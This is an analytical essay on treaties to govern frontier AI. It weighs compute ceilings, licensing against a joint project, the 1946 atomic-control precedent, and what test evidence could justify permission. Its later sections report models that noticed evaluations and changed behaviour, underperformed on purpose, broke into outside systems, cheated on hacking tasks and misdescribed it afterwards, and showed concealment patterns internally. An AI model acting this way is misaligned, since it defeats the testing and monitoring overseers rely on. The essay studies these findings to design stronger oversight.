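The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, also wanted an international approach. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their request that the US government support an international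 effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The letter shows that many people who build AI want the option of slowing down, but it contains no limit that a treaty could adopt.

A much more specific proposal, posted on an online forum, sets two compute thresholds. Inspectors must watch any training run above the lower one, and training above the higher one, the ceiling, is forbidden by default. The ceiling would rise slightly every day on a published schedule. This would avoid the sudden jump in capability that could follow a pause if developers all started the large runs they had been waiting to do.

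The proposal doesn't specify how much the ceiling would rise each day. At 0.1% a day, it would be 44% higher after a year and reach ten times its original level after a little over six years. If Epoch AI's estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year is right, the computation used to train frontier models has grown about 0.4% a day, a rate at which it increases tenfold in less than two years.

Better training methods could undo much of the slowdown. If they tripled in a year what developers got from each FLOP, a ceiling that rose by 44% would still allow the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computation. The forum proposal would therefore let a neutral international board of experts quickly lower the thresholds after such a discovery. It would also count the computation behind any earlier model that a developer built on or used to generate training data, so that developers could not use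 distillation to avoid the limits.

A developer that wanted to exceed the ceiling would need to convince a supermajority of the expert board that its safety mechanisms were adequate. Every party to the agreement would then have to consent. This is at least as strict as the process for exceptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, where only the United States and China have a veto at first. But developers would have less need for exceptions, because those willing to wait could proceed once the ceiling had risen far enough.

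A fixed schedule is predictable, and companies would find it hard to lobby against a number that changes automatically. However, the ceiling would keep rising even if alignment research stalled. Amodei's thresholds would avoid this by making progress depend on safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, similarly proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

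OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The plan also relies on agreement among companies and doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, both of which a treaty would need to settle.

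### Objections to a speed limit

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting the bill he wrote with Sanders, writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A speed limit would still let developers build superintelligence eventually, and if nobody had learned to control it by then, the limit would only have delayed the disaster. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

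A treaty that bound every major power would weaken the argument about authoritarian states but not the other two. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He thinks Amodei asserts that they will be enough without arguing for it.

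Mowshowitz also doubts that the first three principles would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and he says developers haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Limited access would also be a serious problem for enforcing the waiting period. A large training run is hard to hide, but inspectors would probably need to be inside the company to know which model its researchers were using.

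David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Freedom Bunker reports a similar argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The worry is reasonable for mandatory tests and audits, which a new competitor would have to pay for as it approached the frontier. It is less convincing for the wait. If only models that advance the frontier trigger it, as under Anthropic's own rule, the leader has to wait while companies behind it can catch up.

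Le Pogam also objected that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. Officials would have less room to punish a company they disliked under a fixed wait or a fixed division of computing power than if they were judging the company's risk. Amodei's plan combines fixed rules with official judgement, since an agency could extend the wait and would set the capability thresholds.

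Some people would slow only the release of models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which may experiment in the laboratory but must test a product before selling it. Slowing releases would protect customers, but it wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. It also wouldn't prevent harm during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies.

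Governments have so far shown little interest in a speed limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. None of them limits how fast a company may advance.

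China might not slow down either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. To guard against the United States being overtaken, Amodei would combine rules at home with stronger controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres and better protection against theft, The National reports. These measures might make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they probably also add to China's suspicion that a shared speed limit is a way to keep it behind.

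AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

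## Whether one developer or several would be safer

Speed limits and licences both assume that several developers will keep competing above the threshold. Supporters of a joint project think this competition is the main danger. American officials faced much the same question in 1946, when they considered who should run the world's atomic plants.

### Time to stop, and nobody to check

When several developers work above the threshold, the least careful one can endanger everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, compared with 10% for a single developer. The risk of theft also rises with the number of developers, because a thief needs the weights of only one frontier model. In practice the gap would be smaller, because developers use similar methods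 and would often make the same mistake, and a regulator might stop a developer that misjudged its model.

A developer without rivals could also stop without being overtaken. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan modelled on Intelsat, predicts that AI systems will do most safety research once they are good enough, so stopping for a month after that point would produce far more safety work than stopping for a month now.

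If there were only one developer, nobody outside it would have comparable models or the experience to spot its mistakes. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests that each had run on the other's models, which a sole developer couldn't arrange. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly so that its scientists would compete with those at Los Alamos and check their work. A joint project could likewise run two rival teams, although both would answer to the same owner.

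That owner would have enormous power if the project succeeded. Forethought weighs this danger and others by comparing its project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, more legitimacy, perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
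| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, probably better security | Power in fewer hands, less innovation |
| A project run by the United Nations | Easier to set up, no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy, and China is less likely to join |

Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than expected and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. The events of 2026 are some evidence against both possibilities. METR's results suggest that AI has already sped up its own development, and commercial incentives didn't stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies.

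### The atomic monopoly of 1946

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control the technology. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began with the obvious answer, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check that their atomic programmes were peaceful.

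The consultants unanimously rejected relying on inspectors to check national nuclear programmes. Peaceful and military programmes used the same ore and many of the same plants, so an inspector could see what a country was doing without learning whether it was for weapons. One plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and those who took it might not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar principle. Countries would also keep suspecting each other, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

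The consultants therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* uses mining to show how this would help inspectors. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has already broken the rules, so inspectors don't have to find out whether the ore is going to peaceful uses, as they would if any country could mine it for those purposes. The authority would also do research, because an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind them.

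*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommends leaving as much work as possible in national and private hands. It also recommends spreading the authority's plants among many countries. A government could seize the plants on its territory, but other countries would have plants too, and the government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI. A developer might train the same general model to design drugs or to attack computer networks, so inspectors can't easily judge a training run by its purpose. If only a joint project may train large models, inspectors need only establish that someone else is training one. However, uranium had few other uses, whereas AI chips have many ordinary commercial uses, so owning them can't be a warning sign as opening a mine was. A government that seized a data centre might also be able to use the finished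 model immediately, instead of needing a year.

The consultants' argument that only a developer knows enough to police other developers also implies that nobody outside a monopoly would know enough to police it. They suggested that a United Nations body could oversee the authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. That body could cut the authority's budget or dismiss its director, but it would struggle to tell whether a model was aligned.

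### Why Baruch failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international authority, though the authority would sometimes manage dangerous plants rather than own them. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add punishments. The consultants had left them out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with no country able to veto it. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

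Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning atomic weapons before discussing how to enforce the ban. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

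The Soviet Union probably wouldn't have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the foreign minister, Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up the American bombs.

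Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They warn against concluding much from the outcome of one case. They also list many ways in which AI differs, including that private companies develop it and that it already matters far more to the economy than atomic energy did then.

The episode provides no evidence about whether a monopoly would have been safe, since nobody tried it. It does suggest that a country with a lead will find it hard to persuade its main rival to accept a monopoly while keeping that lead. Forethought's plan has the same weakness with China. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. That is plausible, but governments adopted the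 partial measures only after several of them had the bomb.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 left atomic development to individual countries. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* records. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

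This was close to the system that the 1946 consultants said would fail, and one of their predictions came true. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so a country can come close to having a weapon while claiming to exercise its rights. Members still disagree about how far those rights go. In May 2026, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) claimed that they cover "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", which includes enrichment. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants the year before.

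The Non-Proliferation Treaty has still done better than the consultants would have expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections explain only part of this. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that the great powers made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy. They protected countries that complied and threatened those that didn't.

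A licensing treaty for AI would need the great powers to accept inspections too. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons doesn't count, since British analysts thought such weapons offered almost nothing that the hydrogen bomb didn't, and the treaty contains no inspections. A monopoly has no precedent either. It would need less intrusive monitoring than licensing, but governments would lose more sovereignty. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that it's too soon to tell which would be more feasible.

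Nuclear weapons were also easier to limit because their value levels off. Once a country can strike back after any attack, extra warheads add little, so the superpowers could agree to cap them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If there isn't one, licensed developers will always have a reason to want more capable AI than their limits allow, and a treaty that licenses several of them will be harder to keep than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

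### Who would control a superintelligence

Some critics argue that an AI treaty would give governments the tools of a police state. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could misuse the parts of their draft that would gather AI chips in monitored places and track researchers. But they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Under a halt, nobody would have that power, and governments would have time to decide how to share it.

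They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This is less persuasive, since existing surveillance won't reassure someone who thinks the government already watches people too closely.

The main reply is a good defence of a halt, because no one gets the dangerous power under a halt. It doesn't defend a joint project that goes on to build superintelligence, because the project would have that power if it succeeded. Scher and colleagues might eventually face this problem, since they suggest that a cautious, globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for lifting their halt.

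Forethought's plan needs a different defence, and Forethought relies on the coalition's membership to provide it. It argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition is very unlikely to want this. Each country would also demand safeguards against the others. To see how much this might help, suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power. The chance that a majority of them want to is about one in 1,100. But this assumes that every leader has an equal vote. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could make most decisions alone, so for those decisions the risk is still 10%. It is also doubtful that the leaders' intentions would be independent, because political movements spread from country to country.

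Licensing several developers would spread power more widely. A would-be dictator would have to take over companies in more than one country, and the countries that resisted would still have strong AI of their own. But having several developers would also make an accident more likely. People therefore have reason to prefer one developer if they worry mainly about losing control of AI, or several if they worry mainly about what people would do with obedient AI.

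### What a country gains by staying out

A joint project can pause for only as long as its lead over the nearest outsider lasts. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months in 2025, and Epoch AI has put the average since 2023 at about seven months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that openly released models generally trail closed ones by more than six months, but by as little as three months in some abilities. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind. All these figures compare released models, so the gap between the best unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

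An allied project without China could therefore pause for perhaps half a year, and only once, because the pause would use up its lead. Forethought hopes the project could extend its lead with larger training runs. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a run three times larger than companies would otherwise attempt is about nine months ahead of the trend, and one ten times larger is about a year and a half ahead. An outsider could close this gap faster by finding better training methods, or all at once by stealing the weights.

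A country outside the project also gains most from racing when the project most needs to stop. While the project is advancing, a country far behind has little hope of overtaking it and might do better to accept the benefits offered to non-members. Once the project pauses because its latest model looks dangerous, that country has a chance to take the lead. Its government might not know why the project paused, or might not believe the explanation.

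*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 had to persuade the United States to share its lead in atomic technology. The report admits that international control would end the American monopoly sooner, but argues that the monopoly would end anyway. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States leads in AI by only months, so it has less to lose by sharing than it had in 1946, but also less to offer China in return.

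If a country broke out of a treaty, other countries might have only a few months to respond. Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's data on known clusters of AI chips in October 2025, when the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000 and the rest of the G7 79,000. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the Chinese chips together would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over an hour and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of today's largest runs, in 50 days. A real attempt would take longer, because the chips are in many places and developers need to experiment before a large run. Nobody knows how far runs of that size are from superintelligence.

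Scher and colleagues accept that a breakout could be quick if countries keep their chips. They estimate that it might take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. A joint project could lengthen the delay somewhat by moving chips and researchers out of national control. Under a licensing system, each leading country would keep complete teams with recent experience, which could start a forbidden training run the day their government left the treaty. Rival countries could start just as quickly, which might deter a government from leaving, or might restart the race as soon as one did.

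### A third developer

Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want another developer rather than a single one. They write for "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies with strong AI research but too little computing power to keep up alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Countries could fall behind if they avoid American and Chinese models, but relying on those models could mean losing access or having to accept worse terms.

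Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling chips, researchers and data. They project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. That is too much for most of these countries to keep paying alone, but a group could afford it. In principle, the 79,000 chips in the rest of the G7 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. The EU also planned five centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, and in November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said there would be seven. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but this includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work in California, so the case for pooling talent is weaker than it sounds.

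Such a partnership could make a licensing treaty work better. Its members would have people who had trained large models and could judge American and Chinese safety claims. The members would also have more say in writing the rules. Members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. The partnership might also help create a joint project, since Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to get better terms from Washington.

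But the partnership would also be one more competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would reach the frontier, and might even surpass it, and that its example would encourage others to compete on safety, but they propose no limit that would bind the other developers. Without a treaty, the two leading powers, which already feel rushed, would have a third competitor to worry about.

### Evidence that would favour each side

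The first useful evidence may come from companies that slow down, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. If competitors use such delays to overtake cautious companies, and those companies then shorten their delays, that would strengthen the case for a single developer. The case for licensing several developers would be much stronger if a leading company stopped when a regulator ordered it to and its competitors stayed within the same limits.

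The case for one guarded site would be stronger if frontier weights were proven to have been stolen from a company, provided that staff from rival countries could work at the site without leaking more. The case for several developers would be stronger if outside testers regularly found dangers that a developer had missed, because a monopoly would lose most of those testers. It would also be stronger if a government used its control over AI companies against its political opponents.

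The best evidence for a joint project would be an agreement between the United States and China to let a shared staff run even one large AI data centre. Until they take a step like this, any joint project will probably have a major rival outside it, so its supporters should expect a lead of months rather than a monopoly.

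## What evidence of safety could justify permission

Under any of these arrangements, officials must decide whether to allow a particular training run before anyone can test the finished model. They also need a rule for doubtful cases, which will be most cases as long as nobody can prove that a large general model is safe.

### Permission before there is a model

Before training, a developer can show inspectors its plan, its security and its tests on earlier models. Scaling laws let the developer forecast fairly well how accurately the new model will predict text, but much less well what the model will be able to do.

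The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, recently got such a forecast wrong. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, though the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If specialists who see models before release can misjudge the next few months this badly, a treaty body shouldn't put much weight on a developer's forecast for a run that will last four months.

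Developers can also notice a change too late. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

A treaty body can reduce the problem by giving permission in stages.

| Permission to | Evidence available by then | Risk that the permission adds |
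|---|---|---|
| Start training | Plan, code, security, tests on earlier models | Theft of the weights, or escape from a training environment |
| Continue past a checkpoint | Tests on the partly trained model | The same, with a more capable model |
| Use the model internally | Tests on the finished model | Sabotage of research, or a faster route to the next model |
| Release the model | Records of internal use, and outside tests | Misuse by customers |

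With monthly checkpoints, an inspector has to forecast only one month of training at a time instead of a whole run, but the evidence still comes from a model that hasn't yet had that training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July, lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Early checkpoints also reveal little about behaviour that developers add in the last part of training.

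Records of real work inside the company are probably the best evidence available before release, but the company can get them only by taking the risk of using the system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using. All four companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before. A treaty would have to make access for outside assessors a condition of permission.

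### Who has to prove what

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves open who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Akash Wasil and colleagues argued in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that developers should bear it. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep specific risks below limits set by a regulator. This evidence could cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

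A decision from November 2026 shows how much the burden of proof matters. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of the company's own progress. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said it believed the model's internal use fell short of that. Mowshowitz cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated fits to the data, 32 gave a speedup of two or more. With this evidence, a regulator could not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the best estimate is below it, and Anthropic could not show that it hadn't, because about a third of the fits reached it. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold after all, based on the progress it expected from future models.

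American chemicals law shows what can happen when the regulator has the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989. Two years later, a court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. The agency didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024, after Congress had changed the law. Drug companies, by contrast, must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

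The main objection to affirmative safety is that it may amount to a ban, since the right to apply is useless to a company if no available evidence could satisfy the regulator. This danger is real, but requiring regulators to state in advance what evidence would be enough seems better than shifting the burden of proof to them, because developers have better information and a wrong approval is harder to reverse than a wrong refusal. For small models well below the frontier, where developers have years of experience, the regulator could reasonably bear the burden instead.

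Company policies don't settle what evidence should justify permission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's standard as a "strong argument", under a policy the company can change at any time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records that Anthropic dropped an earlier version's commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

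### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A test is much better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

That is right about the models' skill, but the danger to a real company could be lower. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An inspector would need to know such details before refusing permission because a model succeeded.

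The simplest reason to grant permission is still that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because inspectors then don't need to know its goals. But this reason disappears as models improve, and the tests also become less informative. A blog post about the Anthropic report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum, so the tests can no longer measure how far a model's abilities exceed them.

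Testers also need to decide beforehand which result would count as failing. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on biology, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have changed that conclusion. If inspectors can't name that number before they see the results, the developer and its competitors will probably argue about it afterwards.

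A model might also underperform on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, either because someone instructs the model to or because the model is trying to get deployed or face less monitoring. Inspectors therefore shouldn't accept a low score unless they can also train the model on the task and see whether its score jumps.

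### Tests of behaviour, and three million trials

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do. Suppose a treaty allowed at most one serious failure in a million tasks. If a model fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it completes them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester would therefore need about three million tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the treaty's limit.

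After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, that upper bound falls to about 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

Repeated testing is cheap for short tasks but expensive for long ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Three million such runs would cost about $500 million and take more than six months with 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel. Even if none of those runs failed, a model that handled 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

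The formula also assumes that failures are scattered at random. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) contrasts scattered failures with systematic ones, in which a model is reliably wrong in the same direction. A systematic failure that occurs only under certain conditions won't appear in three million trials that leave those conditions out.

In Anthropic's records, the rate of unsafe behavior depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the search had missed.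 A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The model's conduct was the same in both calculations, but most of the extra transcripts probably gave it no chance to break into anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when AISI ran its own cyber tests in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on. A developer could honestly report a different rate by testing on different tasks, so inspectors should choose the tasks themselves and concentrate on situations in which the model has both a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

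### When a model recognises the test

The formula fails altogether if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one alignment test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

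Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it is being tested, which happens in 96% of test runs and never in real use. Of three million clean trials, only the other 4%, or 120,000, would provide information about real use. They would show a failure rate below one in 40,000, a bound 25 times weaker than the tester believed. If the model suspected a test in every run, no number of trials would provide information about real use.

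AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. If it wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work, it might behave the same way in tests and in ordinary work. The important question is whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, and there is little evidence on that.

Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, its investigators concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The pseudonymous cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, and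 an inspector needs that estimate more than any other figure. Testers with access to the weights can try to get it by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and repeating the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some tests.

Without such a comparison, an improved score could reflect either better training or the model recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic replayed the July incident, but that the two organisations disagree about which explanation is correct.

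Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. This suggests a treaty rule under which one serious failure could be enough to refuse permission, but no number of good results would be enough to grant it.

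AISI already treats its own good test results as limited evidence of safety. It saw no spontaneous sabotage when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would undermine safety research. But AISI doesn't consider this enough to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised the test and AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios.

AI inspectors would need complete logs and could not rely on interviewing the model instead, although nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by questioning staff. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 runs each on hacking tasks with clear rules, and the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

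Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, suggests measuring how well a model can avoid detection and using the result to decide how far to trust its good behaviour. If a model is good enough at avoiding detection, inspectors shouldn't expect an alignment assessment to catch it even if it is coherently misaligned. They could run this test first, since its result would determine how much they could rely on the others.

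### Evidence from inside the model

Nobody can read a goal directly from a model's weights, so researchers look for internal patterns that accompany particular ideas. These patterns sometimes contradict what the model says. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers found patterns associated with concealment in an early version of Mythos Preview when its visible behaviour looked harmless. An inspector who read only the model's output would have had no reason to worry.

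In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is a good reason to give treaty inspectors the weights and training data, though finding one planted objective in a fairly weak model is easier than showing that a strong model has none.

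Evidence from inside a model works better for refusing permission than for granting it, because researchers can recognise the patterns they have learned to look for but have no complete list of the model's thoughts to check against. Their interpretations of those patterns may also be wrong. Developers could spoil the evidence by training a model until the warning signs disappear, so a licence should require them to disclose whether they used such signs in training.

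### Safety cases

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, which inspectors can then challenge claim by claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains something close to a safety case for misalignment. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". A third is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way.

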